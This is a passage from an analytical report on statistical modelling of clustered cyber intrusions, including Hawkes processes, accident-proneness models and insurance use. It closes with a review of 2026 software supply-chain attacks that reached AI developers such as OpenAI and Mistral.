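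*Contagion in Cybersecurity Attacks* (Baldwin, Gheyas and colleagues, 2016) was an early application of Hawkes processes to cybersecurity. It used daily data from January 2003 to February 2011 from DShield, which pools firewall logs from volunteer companies. The data covered attacks on ten internet services, including email, databases, web servers and ssh, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Ssh alone had an average of 2.8 million recorded attacks a day. The model combined smooth random movement in each series with sudden jumps, and a jump in one series could raise the chance of jumps in all ten.

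The raw series had little in common, with correlations between −0.37 and 0.51. After the model separated out the jumps, the associations between services were all positive and mostly strong. The correlation between ssh and IMAP, an email service, rose from 0.12 to 0.87. Baldwin and colleagues took this as strong evidence of contagion.

A firewall log records attempts that the firewall mostly blocked, so these "attacks" are not intrusions, and one is unlikely to cause another by giving the attacker access. A common cause is more likely. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that attacks cluster because attackers bundle several techniques into new tools, and activity rises when a tool comes into use. Their matrix of associations is also symmetric, so it can't show whether attacks on one service trigger attacks on another or the reverse.

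They also concluded that attacks on ssh and on secure web servers signal more attacks elsewhere. They based this on the matrix's eigenvectors, sets of weights that summarise its main patterns. Every entry in this matrix is positive, so the weights for the strongest pattern must all have the same sign. Both sets in the accepted manuscript mix positive and negative weights, so the conclusion is doubtful.

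In *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020) grouped the data breaches in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list by type of breach and type of target. They found that a breach raised the later rate of breaches both in its own group and in other groups. An exponential kernel, in which the effect is strongest immediately, fitted worse than one with a delay. For example, the kernel c u e^(−δu) starts at zero, peaks after a time 1/δ and then fades.

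The delay could be the time attackers need to exploit what they stole. It could also come from the data, since the list records when breaches became public, and two clients of one hacked supplier may announce their losses weeks apart.

The fitted model gives a joint distribution of the times of future breaches. An insurer can use it to estimate the number of breaches that only an exceptionally bad year would exceed, which a model of independent breaches would underestimate. But the number of kernels grows with the square of the number of groups, so six groups need 36. That is a lot to estimate from a list in which Edwards and colleagues found only 2,253 usable breaches.

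### Why common causes look like contagion

In the invented series, eight of the 14 victims installed the same poisoned update. If they did so over a few days, an analyst who knows only the dates sees one intrusion followed quickly by seven more. A Hawkes fit treats the seven as triggered, so it gives an n of roughly 7/14 = 0.5. The true value is 0, because no victim gave the attacker a way into another.

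The yearly totals would not reveal the mistake. With n = 0.5, the average chain has two victims, the same as the average campaign in the series, and the long-run dispersion index is 4, compared with 5 from the campaign table. The eight-victim campaign would not look unusual either, because the chance that at least one of seven chains has eight or more victims is about 17%.

Boumezoued and colleagues addressed this by adding outside events to the intensity:

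h(t) = λ + Σ m e^(−δ(t − tᵢ)) + Σ w e^(−δ(t − vₖ))

Here vₖ are the dates on which software flaws became public, and each new flaw raises the attack rate by w for a while.

In a simulation with a true branching ratio of 0.71, a fit that included the outside events gave 0.69, while a fit that left them out gave 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit. The settings were extreme, though. Forty outside events arrived each day, each directly triggering about 14 attacks, and the expected rate climbed from 5 attacks a day to about 900 in only three days. A steep climb with no visible cause looks like runaway contagion, so the example shows that leaving out outside events can bias the estimate, but it exaggerates the likely size of the bias.

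The test on real data used Hackmageddon's 2,528 attacks from 2021 to fit the model and its 2022 attacks for validation. It compared three lists of vulnerabilities, each containing the one before it. The first contains the vulnerabilities that Hackmageddon links to attacks, the second is CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and the third is the US National Vulnerability Database, limited to vulnerabilities with a severity score above 5 out of 10.

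| Outside events in the model | Flaws in 2021 | n | Mean chain size | Dispersion index from n | Test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | 2.6 | 6.6 | – |
| Flaws in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0.048 |
| Known exploited flaws | 175 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 0.051 |
| National Vulnerability Database | 17,829 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.17 |

The mean sizes and indices follow from n by the formulas above. When the model includes no outside events, it attributes 61% of attacks to earlier attacks. With the longest list of outside events, the share is 36%. Boumezoued and colleagues conclude that the standard model greatly overstates contagion.

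The evidence for that conclusion comes almost entirely from the last row. The 95% interval for m runs from 0.69 to 1.09 with the first list and from 0.67 to 1.10 with the second, so the changes from 0.61 to 0.58 and 0.56 could easily be noise. The p-values of 0.048 and 0.051 are practically the same, although they fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% limit. Boumezoued and colleagues also report that the likelihood improves as the list grows, but these values are not comparable. With outside events, the likelihood includes a term for the dates of the flaws, so each fit describes different data. Their squared error for attack counts is comparable and falls by about a fifth.

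With the longest list, about 49 flaws a day enter the model, and each directly triggers only 0.04 attacks. If flaws arrived as a Poisson process, as the model assumes, together they would trigger a fairly steady 2.0 attacks a day, give or take 0.3. This would be almost the same as a slightly higher base rate, so it could not explain much clustering. The drop to 0.36 must therefore come from unevenness in the listing of flaws that the Poisson assumption leaves out. The cause may be the working week, since the people who publish flaws and the people who report attacks probably both do less at weekends. If so, the list partly reflects the day of the week.

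The estimate of 0.36 still includes the effects of common causes such as stolen passwords for a shared platform or a poisoned update, and of every other common cause that is not a published flaw. Hillairet (2026) reports a later calibration in *Multivariate Self-Exciting Processes with Dependencies (MSPD)*, with m = 0.83 and δ = 2.37 per day, which gives n ≈ 0.35. She too says contagion explains only part of the clustering.

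### What an 11-hour half-life can and cannot mean

In the fit without outside events, δ is about 1.5 per day, so the effect of an attack halves every 11 hours. The 95% interval for δ gives a half-life between 9 and 14 hours. Even with the later attacks in the chain included, 98% of the effect is gone after a week. The 2026 calibration gives a shorter half-life of about 7 hours.

Hackmageddon gives the date of an attack but not the hour, and in 2021 it listed about seven attacks a day. A half-life shorter than one day therefore mostly measures how many attacks share a date or fall on neighbouring dates. Reporting habits can produce the same pattern. The fit implies a dispersion index of about 2.4 for daily counts. If, for illustration, the database listed a third as many attacks on a weekend day as on a weekday, independent attacks would have a daily index of about 2.0. Bunched announcements,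 such as the Friday disclosures that Edwards and colleagues suspected, would raise it further.

An 11-hour half-life also can't represent slow campaigns. Under the fitted kernel, fewer than one in 30,000 directly triggered attacks would come more than a week after the attack that triggered them, so the model practically rules out an intruder who waits a week before using a stolen password. The Log4j flaw accounts for 30 rows in Hackmageddon, and the 14 that list "Multiple Organizations" as the target run from December 2021 to June 2022. The model treats common causes as contagion, which raises the estimate of n, and misses contagion that takes weeks, which lowers it.

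Boumezoued and colleagues motivate their model partly by the 90.63% correlation between the numbers of attacks in consecutive months from 2018 to 2022. The number of attacks doubled over those years.

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,310 | 1,788 | 2,321 | 2,528 | 2,649 |

Growth alone produces such a correlation, because months early in the period all have low counts and later months all have high ones. If each month's count were drawn independently from a Poisson distribution with that year's monthly average as its mean, the correlation between neighbouring months would be about 89%. The published figure is almost exactly what we would expect without contagion. The fitted Hawkes model, with its constant base rate and quick decay, would give only about 3%, so it doesn't explain the correlation.

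Validation on 2022 was a mild test because that year had the slowest growth in the series. The fit to 2021 implies about 2,530 attacks a year with a standard deviation of about 130, and the actual number in 2022 was 2,649. A Poisson forecast with the same mean would have missed by more than two standard deviations, so the wider Hawkes range did help. Hillairet counts more than 19,000 events for 2018 to 2024, which leaves at least 8,400 for 2023 and 2024 together, or about 4,200 a year. A model with a constant base rate would have missed that by a wide margin, though part of the increase may come from wider database coverage. Her calibration implies about 4,150 attacks a year with almost the same n, so the growth shows up in the base rate and the number of published flaws, not in stronger triggering.

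### What clustering changes for insurers and defenders

In a Poisson model, one extra insurance claim adds one claim to the year's total. In a Hawkes model with n = 0.35, it adds 1.54 on average, including itself, because each claim can trigger others. Changing n hardly affects the average forecast, since the model is fitted to match the observed rate, but it does affect the spread. Boumezoued and colleagues found that adding longer lists of vulnerabilities narrowed the yearly forecast without moving its centre, so an insurer would set aside less capital but charge similar premiums.

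They also modelled an insurer that can help five policyholders a day during a ten-day outbreak and starts its countermeasures on day three. It can lower the base rate, for instance through staff vigilance, or weaken the influence of past attacks by faster patching. Cutting the base rate by about a third kept average daily cases within capacity, while weakening the influence of past attacks changed little. This result depends on how quickly an attack's effect decays. If it fades within hours, there is little left to suppress by day three. In their example with a slower decay, weakening the influence of past attacks mattered more. They also assume that new flaws have no effect once the response begins, which lowers the long-run rate from 7.0 to 3.8 attacks a day before the insurer does anything else.

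Clustering also changes when a firm should spend on security. The standard model, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, balances the cost of extra protection against the expected loss it prevents. Under two common assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a firm should spend at most about 37% of that expected loss. The model covers a single decision, so it doesn't address when to spend.

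Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, let the firm adjust its spending continuously while attacks arrive as a Hawkes process and old protection loses value. Each attack temporarily makes others more likely, so the best plan is to spend more right after an attack and less during quiet periods. If attacks arrived as a Poisson process with a known rate, past attacks would carry no information about future ones, and the firm could fix its spending plan in advance. Callegaro and colleagues report significant gains from the adaptive plan over both a fixed budget and a plan that assumes Poisson arrivals.

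The gains depend on clusters lasting long enough for the firm to react. One simulated path in the paper uses parameters equivalent to n = 0.6 and a half-life of about 17 days, about 37 times the 11 hours estimated from Hackmageddon. Few firms could buy and install useful protection within 11 hours. Callegaro and colleagues also assume that losses are independent of the timing of attacks, though they acknowledge that attacks in a real cluster may become both more frequent and more damaging.

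In their model, an attack raises the rate of further attacks whether or not it succeeds, and security spending lowers only the chance that an attack gets through. The firm therefore doesn't need to know why attacks cluster, because a recent attack is a warning whether it triggers the next one or merely shares a cause with it. But cutting the links between victims, for example by cancelling stolen passwords quickly, can shorten a campaign only if one intrusion leads to another.

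## Choosing a model when the data are few

Yearly counts rarely reveal why intrusions cluster. Suppose an insurer lists last year's number of victims in each of 200 portfolios of 50 firms, and the totals follow a negative binomial. At least three mechanisms could produce exactly that distribution:

- The portfolios differ in a lasting way. Each has its own constant rate of intrusions, and the rates follow a gamma distribution.
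- Common shocks hit the portfolios. All have the same campaign rate, and campaign sizes follow a logarithmic distribution.
- Intrusions are contagious. All portfolios start the year with the same rate, and every intrusion adds the same amount to the rate in its own portfolio.

If the analyst instead follows one group for several years, lasting differences between groups cannot explain the overdispersion, but it could still come from common shocks, contagion or a rate that varies from year to year.

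### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians met this problem in records of factory accidents. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, asked whether workers who had several accidents were unlucky or especially prone to them. Statisticians call it true contagion if an accident changes the worker's later risk, and apparent contagion if workers differ from the start and each keeps a constant risk. Greenwood and Yule expected both to occur in practice.

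One of their examples covers about 650 women who made explosive shells for five weeks.

| Accidents | Women observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 1 | 7 |

They derived the negative binomial from constant but unequal risks, so no accident in that model affects a later one. They also worked out the opposite model, in which everyone starts equal and the risk changes after each accident, with one rate for people with no accidents, another for people with one, and so on. Each extra rate lets the analyst match one more row of the table, so this model can match any distribution of counts, and a good fit is no evidence for it.

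The extra rates are also very uncertain. When Greenwood and Yule fitted this model to cancer cases in 2,865 houses, the estimated rate jumped from 0.16 after one case to 0.95 after two. Only 27 houses had two or more cases, and the standard error of the second rate was about 0.4.

In George Pólya's urn, the standard model of true contagion, each ball drawn is put back with extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. The continuous-time version gives a negative binomial distribution, and many researchers inferred real contagion whenever that distribution fitted well. Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, saw no justification for this inference. He gave the example of football, where goals per game look contagious. This could be because scoring makes a team more likely to score again, or because teams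 differ in skill.

The match between the two explanations extends beyond the totals. Suppose a firm belongs to a population with an average of μ intrusions a year and dispersion parameter r, and has had k intrusions after t years. In Pólya's process its current rate is

μ(r + k) / (r + μt)

If firms instead have constant rates that follow a gamma distribution, this is also the best estimate of a firm's rate given its record. The two models assign the same probability to every sequence of dates, so even a perfect record of dates can't show which one is right. For the shell makers, r is about 1, so both models predict that a woman with one accident will have about twice as many accidents in the next five weeks as a woman with none.

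An insurer can set next year's premium without knowing whether the contagion is real, but it matters to someone deciding how to reduce accidents, because preventing the first accident prevents later ones only if the contagion is real.

Bates and Neyman set out the problem of telling the models apart in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (1952) and took it up in a second part, *True or False Contagion* (1952). In their contagion model, a worker's risk can depend on both past accidents and time in the job, which stands for experience. Kemp and Kemp reviewed five competing models in *Accident Proneness* (2005) and noted that several can lead to the same count distributions. They concluded that identifying the right model in order to reduce accidents "has proved largely ineffective".

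### Evidence that separates the explanations

Accident researchers often had only counts per worker, but intrusion investigators can usually learn more about who the victims were, when the attackers got in and how.

Repeat victims suggest lasting differences between firms, but a few repeats are weak evidence. The invented series contains 63 pairs of victim rows from different campaigns. If all 50 firms had equal risk, each pair would have a 1 in 50 chance of being the same firm, so we would expect 1.3 repeats by chance. A firm's record can also be misleading because, as Leslie and colleagues point out, a less capable security provider may have missed earlier intrusions, and a merger or new management can change the firm's risk.

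Repeat intrusions at one firm can also result from contagion, for example if the intruders left a back door. In that case the repeats should follow soon after the first intrusion and use access gained in it. If the firm is an easier target, the repeats should be spread over the whole record.

Simultaneous victims point to a common shock, provided that the dates are dates of entry and not of announcement.

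The best evidence of contagion is a sequence of intrusions in which the attackers entered one firm with something they took from another, such as a password or a signing key. A sequence alone isn't enough, because a criminal group working through a list of targets also produces one. The infected device at Mistral is the kind of link to look for.

### The three models compared

| Model | What it assumes | Least data it needs | Question it answers | How failure shows |
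|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | The rate varies between periods, independently from one to the next | Counts for about ten periods, at least one of them bad | How wide should the range for next year's total be? | One campaign accounts for all the excess variance, or r fails to grow with the length of the window |
| Compound Poisson | Campaigns arrive independently, and their sizes are unrelated | A campaign table, plus outside data on large campaigns | How likely is one campaign to hit many firms? | Campaign counts are overdispersed, or a new campaign exceeds the largest size the model allows |
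| Hawkes | Each event raises the rate of later ones in the same way | Dates of entry for 100 or more events, plus dates of known common causes | How much does an intrusion raise the risk over the next days or weeks? | n drops when common causes enter the model, or the rescaled gaps are correlated |

The minimum amounts of data are rules of thumb, not established limits.

### A procedure for fewer than about twenty campaigns

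Statistical tests can't choose reliably between these models when the record is this short. Even with ten years of counts, the dispersion test fails to detect a true dispersion index of 2 about half the time.

Abraham and colleagues had a similar problem with 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, spread over 128 months. They fitted a model with six hidden states, choosing six to match their six-phase framework because the counts were too sparse for formal model selection. No incident occurred in 57% of the months. A Poisson process with the same average would leave 56% of months empty, so the empty months don't justify a more complicated model. They judged the model inadequate on its own and recommended that domain experts decide on the phase.

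For intrusions, it is safer to fix most of the model in advance and vary the part that the data can't settle.

1. Group the victims into campaigns and count the campaigns. Keep the loose grouping as an alternative.
2. Treat the number of campaigns as Poisson and report λ with its exact interval.
3. List the campaign sizes separately instead of folding them into a yearly victim rate.
4. Pick several size distributions, including at least one with a heavy tail, and use outside data where they exist. Discard any that the recorded sizes clearly contradict.
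5. Answer the practical question under each combination of λ and size distribution, and repeat this for the loose grouping.
6. Report the lowest and highest answers, along with the assumptions behind each.

Suppose we want to estimate, for the invented series, the probability that a single campaign will hit at least ten of the 50 firms next year. Seven campaigns in ten years give λ = 0.7, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.44.

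| Campaign sizes | Campaigns with 10 or more victims | Yearly chance, λ = 0.28 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recorded sizes, 1 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic, mean 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 13% |

The zeros in the first row mean only that no such campaign has happened yet, so the useful range is 0.2% to 13%. The seven recorded sizes can't narrow this range much because they are compatible with any α from about 0.8 to 3.8. The uncertainty in λ changes the answer about fivefold, and the choice among the last three size distributions changes it about twelvefold. The analyst would therefore learn more from outside data on large campaigns than from a few more years of watching the same firms.

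### When a Poisson model is enough, and when to avoid a Hawkes model

A plain Poisson model is enough for questions about the number of campaigns. For example, the chance of at least one victim next year depends only on the campaign rate λ, and for the invented series it is 1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%. A Poisson model fitted to the 14 victims instead would give 75%.

A Poisson model of victims is also adequate if no campaign could plausibly reach more than one firm in the group, or if the group is a single firm. It is not adequate for estimating the chance that several firms are compromised together, even if the counts pass the dispersion test.

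A Hawkes model is not worth fitting to twenty events. Even if investigators knew which intrusion led to which and could count the direct offspring of each one, the standard error of the branching ratio n would be about √(n/N) for N events. If n is 0.5 and there are 20 events, the 95% interval for n runs from 0.19 to 0.81, which corresponds to a long-run dispersion index between 1.5 and 28. With 100 events, the index would still lie between 2.4 and 7.7. In practice, analysts have to infer the links from dates, so their uncertainty is greater.

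More events won't help if they are dated by disclosure or if their dates are much coarser than the delay between linked intrusions. The model also needs to include known common causes, since Boumezoued and colleagues nearly halved their estimate of n by changing which list of software flaws they included.

### Checking a model on years it has not seen

Testing a model on the data used to fit it makes the model look too good. Greenwood and Yule showed this with 10,000 invented cases. When they compared the counts with a Poisson distribution whose rate they had fixed in advance at 0.1, the probability of a fit at least as bad was 0.32. When they estimated the rate from the counts, as 0.1059, that probability rose above 0.9.

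To compare models with a held-out check, the analyst sets one year aside, fits each model to the other years and records the probability it gives to the missing year's count. After repeating this for every year, the analyst adds up the logarithms of each model's probabilities. The model with the highest total has forecast best.

In the invented series, year five is the only hard test of the models. When fitted to the other nine years, the negative binomial reduces to the Poisson model, and the chance of nine or more victims in a year is about 1 in 100 million under both. Under the earlier negative binomial, the chance was 2.4%, but only because the fit included year five.

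A compound Poisson model that draws campaign sizes from the recorded ones also fails in this way, because the five remaining campaigns each had one victim. If sizes instead follow a power law with α = 1.5, taken from outside data, a campaign with eight or more victims has about a 2.4% chance each year and a 22% chance over a decade. The check identifies models that rule out a bad year, but one bad year can't show which of the other models is best.

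Which data to hold out depends on the forecast. Leslie and colleagues left out one organisation at a time and predicted its intrusions from the other 40. This suits a security contractor who must quote a price to a new client, but to test a forecast for next year, the analyst should fit the model to earlier years and test it on later ones. All victims of one campaign should be on the same side of the split, or the model will be fitted to part of a campaign it is tested on. The latest year may also be incomplete, since reports of the self-driving incidents lagged by 170 days on average.

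### Common incidents and rare campaigns by states

A model can pass these checks on common, small incidents and still provide little information about campaigns by states. In a record with 500 criminal intrusions and two state campaigns, the criminal intrusions determine nearly all of the score.

Bates and Neyman faced a similar problem in choosing people for dangerous jobs such as flying. A pilot's first severe accident is often the last, so they asked whether minor accidents could predict severe ones. This works only if people prone to one kind are also prone to the other, and they insisted that only data could settle that. They assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of the expected number of severe ones, an assumption they called very strong. It fitted several sets of accident data well, but they had no data on severe accidents to test it directly.

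Extrapolating from criminal intrusions to state campaigns requires assuming that the ratio between them is the same at every firm. This is doubtful, because spies choose targets for their information, while many criminals attack whichever firms are easy to enter. Public databases can't supply the ratio. Abraham and colleagues warn that collections based on media reports contain too few minor events and too many prominent ones.

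State campaigns therefore need their own rate, λ. If none has reached the 50 firms in ten years, the 95% upper limit on λ is 3/10 = 0.3 campaigns a year. The number of criminal intrusions in the same record doesn't change this limit. The limit is valid only if someone would have noticed a state campaign, and the SolarWinds attackers went undetected for more than a year.

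## Which intrusions have reached more than one AI developer

In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign got into both OpenAI and Mistral, and each company has confirmed that it was affected. This is the clearest public case of one campaign reaching more than one AI developer, meaning a company that trains its own large AI models. The campaign spread through shared software rather than attacking either company directly. Attackers also poisoned two other widely used tools in 2026, Axios and LiteLLM, but the evidence that those attacks compromised AI developers is much weaker.

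### Mini Shai-Hulud and the TanStack packages

The security company Socket dates the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspects TeamPCP is behind it, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. An earlier wave hit JavaScript packages related to the business-software company SAP. The wave that reached the AI developers began on 11 May with TanStack, a set of free libraries for building web interfaces. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

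The attacker did not need a maintainer's password. TanStack's own account, reprinted in traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the steps:

1. On 10 May the attacker copied TanStack's code repository on GitHub, gave the copy an unrelated name and added malicious code to it.
2. The next morning the attacker proposed the copy's changes as an edit to the real project. An automated check ran the proposed code without waiting for a maintainer to approve it.
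3. The code planted malware in the project's build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, but the malware stayed in the cache.
4. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started a release build. The build loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware copied a temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory.
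5. The malware used that token to publish the poisoned packages at 19:20 and again at 19:26. To npm they looked like genuine TanStack releases.

An outside researcher reported the malware about half an hour after the first poisoned release. TanStack had no alert of its own and admits it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which drew attention. npm does not normally let a publisher withdraw a package that others depend on, so most of the poisoned versions could still be installed for hours afterwards.

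Anyone who installed one of these versions ran a credential stealer. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, lists its targets as keys to Amazon and Google cloud accounts, npm and GitHub tokens, and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. The malware was also a worm that searched npm for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware inside.

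Nobody has published the number of victims. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TanStack has more than 177 million downloads a week, but that figure covers all of its packages, and the attack did not affect several package families. TanStack listed the number of people who downloaded the poisoned versions as an open question.

### OpenAI's two devices

The malware infected two employee devices at OpenAI. It used these employees' access to reach a limited set of internal source code repositories and took what the company calls limited credential material. OpenAI found that no other code or information was affected, and it saw no sign that the attackers had used the credentials or come back. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems, user data or intellectual property.

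The repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Computers use a signing certificate to check that a program comes from the company named on it, so a thief could use OpenAI's to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers took any of the certificates, but it replaced them all as a precaution and gave macOS users until 12 June to update their apps. It found no malware signed in its name.

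The malware could also have copied source code from OpenAI's repositories but apparently did not. That fits a tool designed to collect passwords and keys automatically from every machine it reaches, and it is weak evidence that nobody had targeted OpenAI specifically.

### Mistral's device and the 5 GB claim

Mistral (2026) traced its part of the campaign to one developer's device and reported no impact on its global infrastructure. The worm published ten poisoned versions of Mistral's software development kits, which customers use to connect their programs to its models. Nine were on npm and one was on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python.

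The nine npm versions were harmless because their starter script looked for a file under the wrong name, according to a copy of Mistral's advisory hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The Python version did work, downloading and running a credential stealer on Linux whenever a program loaded the package. It was available for roughly three hours.

The first poisoned Mistral package appeared on npm at 22:45, less than three and a half hours after the first poisoned TanStack release. A Hawkes model with a half-life of hours can represent contagion this fast. One wrong file name stopped the worm from spreading through nine of the ten packages, which shows how unstable a branching ratio can be. TanStack, however, was a common shock to OpenAI and Mistral.

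TeamPCP then offered about 5 GB of Mistral's files for sale. According to TechRadar, the group claimed to have 450 repositories of source code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and running models. It asked for $25,000, invited Mistral to buy the files, and threatened to release everything for free if it found no buyer within a week.

Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system and briefly contaminated some of its packages. It denied that the affected data belonged to its core code repositories, and said the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. Its advisory, last updated on 14 May, mentions the infected device but no stolen repositories.

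Both sides agree that an intrusion happened but disagree about the value of what the attackers took. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence that the files were authentic. TechRadar's article treats the theft of 450 repositories as fact, but that number comes only from the sellers, who had a reason to exaggerate. The low price makes a full set of training code seem unlikely, although thieves who wanted a quick sale might also ask for little.

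Other victims did not build AI models. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a breach of the monitoring-software company's GitHub environment that did not reach its customers' systems. The campaign's size S is at least 2 in a study that counts only AI developers, although the whole campaign was much larger.

### The Axios compromise

Six weeks earlier, an attacker had compromised Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), written for Google's threat intelligence group, describes how the attacker took over a maintainer's account and added a malicious component to two new versions. These were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026. The two release lines normally have over 100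 million and 83 million downloads a week.

The component installed a back door on Windows, macOS and Linux that contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions. The installer then tried to delete itself and restore the original files to hide its traces.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korea-linked group active since at least 2018. The back door is an updated version of one the group had used before, and some of the servers and network addresses overlap with those from its earlier operations. The attack is hard to classify as either criminal or state activity because UNC1069 is financially motivated as well as linked to North Korea.

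OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated job the company used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions of Axios. The job had access to a signing certificate, but OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the steps that the certificate was "likely not successfully exfiltrated". It replaced the certificate anyway and required macOS users to update the apps by 8 May.

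The Axios case might count as an intrusion under Leslie and colleagues' rule of confirmed malware activity, because the attackers' code ran inside OpenAI's build process. It would not count under the stricter SolarWinds rule, because OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers went on to use their access. The case is therefore best recorded as an exposure, with a note that a looser count would include it.

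### Two hits on OpenAI in six weeks

The malicious versions of Axios and TanStack appeared 41 days apart, and both reached OpenAI. That could mean OpenAI is more exposed than its competitors, or it could be chance.

Judging by the numbers alone, chance could explain both the overlap in victims and the short gap between the attacks. If the Axios attack reached one of five equally exposed developers at random and the TanStack attack reached two, the chance that the Axios victim was also a TanStack victim would be 40%. Two attacks on random days of the same year fall within 41 days of each other 21% of the time. Attacks were also unusually frequent that spring, which raised the risk for every company that used open-source packages. Trivy, LiteLLM, Axios, the SAP packages and TanStack were all compromised between March and May.

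OpenAI's own explanation is better evidence of higher exposure. In March, the signing job had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a computer refuse package versions released less than a chosen time ago. OpenAI then sped up the rollout of this and other controls, but the two devices infected in May still had the same gap because they had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the download.

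A waiting period works well against this kind of attack because outsiders usually find poisoned packages quickly.

| Poisoned package | Date (2026) | Time until removal or public warning |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 24 March | Removed after about 40 minutes |
| Axios | 31 March | Removed after about 3 hours |
| TanStack | 11 May | Public warning after about 30 minutes, removal hours later |
| Mistral, npm | 11–12 May | Removed after 3 hours 8 minutes |
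| Mistral, PyPI | 12 May | Removed after roughly 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, PyPI | 21 October | Quarantined after 1 hour 44 minutes |

A one-day wait would probably have blocked all six. Nobody outside the other AI developers knows whether they had such a setting, so OpenAI may have been no more careless than the rest.

OpenAI's case may also have been more visible. The company had to tell millions of macOS users to update their apps, and could hardly do so without giving a reason. A competitor with the same infection but no signing certificates on the affected machine could have changed its passwords quietly. The evidence therefore supports a temporary weakness at OpenAI, but not a lasting difference between OpenAI and its competitors.

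Nothing suggests that the first attack caused the second. Researchers attribute them to different groups, and the poisoned packages arrived by separate routes.

### LiteLLM, poisoned twice

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Its users therefore often keep keys for several AI services in one place, which makes it attractive to credential thieves.

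The first compromise came on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, where they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and SSH keys and sent them to a website with a name resembling LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, the security scanner it used to check its code. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and reportedly used credentials stolen there to get into LiteLLM's publishing process. Larsen and colleagues attribute both attacks to TeamPCP.

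If that account is right, it is a clear example of contagion. Larsen and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after these attacks. A stolen password works until someone changes it, so the chain could continue long after the original malware is gone.

The second compromise began on 27 May, when a LiteLLM employee accidentally published a master key in a public repository. The company noticed and decided to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October an unknown attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token with full control of LiteLLM's code, and then stole the tokens of two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) bases this account on the company's statement.

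LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it.

The October version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers also distributed malicious packages through Docker, which distributes software in ready-made bundles. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker bundle had been safe in March, so users who assumed it was still safe in October were exposed.

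These were probably two campaigns. They used different routes, happened seven months apart, and nobody has identified the October attacker. An analyst could still group them loosely under a shared cause, since users who depended on LiteLLM faced both.

The 49,000 downloads Martin reported for the October release measure exposure, but the gap between exposed and compromised organisations may be smaller than it was for SolarWinds. The SolarWinds attackers chose by hand which back doors to open, while a credential stealer takes whatever it finds on every machine where it runs.

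For attacks of this kind it helps to record three stages separately:

- **Exposed.** The organisation downloaded or installed the poisoned version.
- **Compromised.** The malware ran and sent credentials to the attackers, or gave them access in some other way.
- **Entered further.** The attackers used the stolen credentials to reach other systems.

None of the statements on either LiteLLM attack names an AI developer at any of these stages. Some AI developers may well use LiteLLM, but the download figure does not show which. If the malware stole a LiteLLM user's key to an OpenAI account, the victim is the user, because the theft did not reach OpenAI's own systems.

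### Shared suppliers

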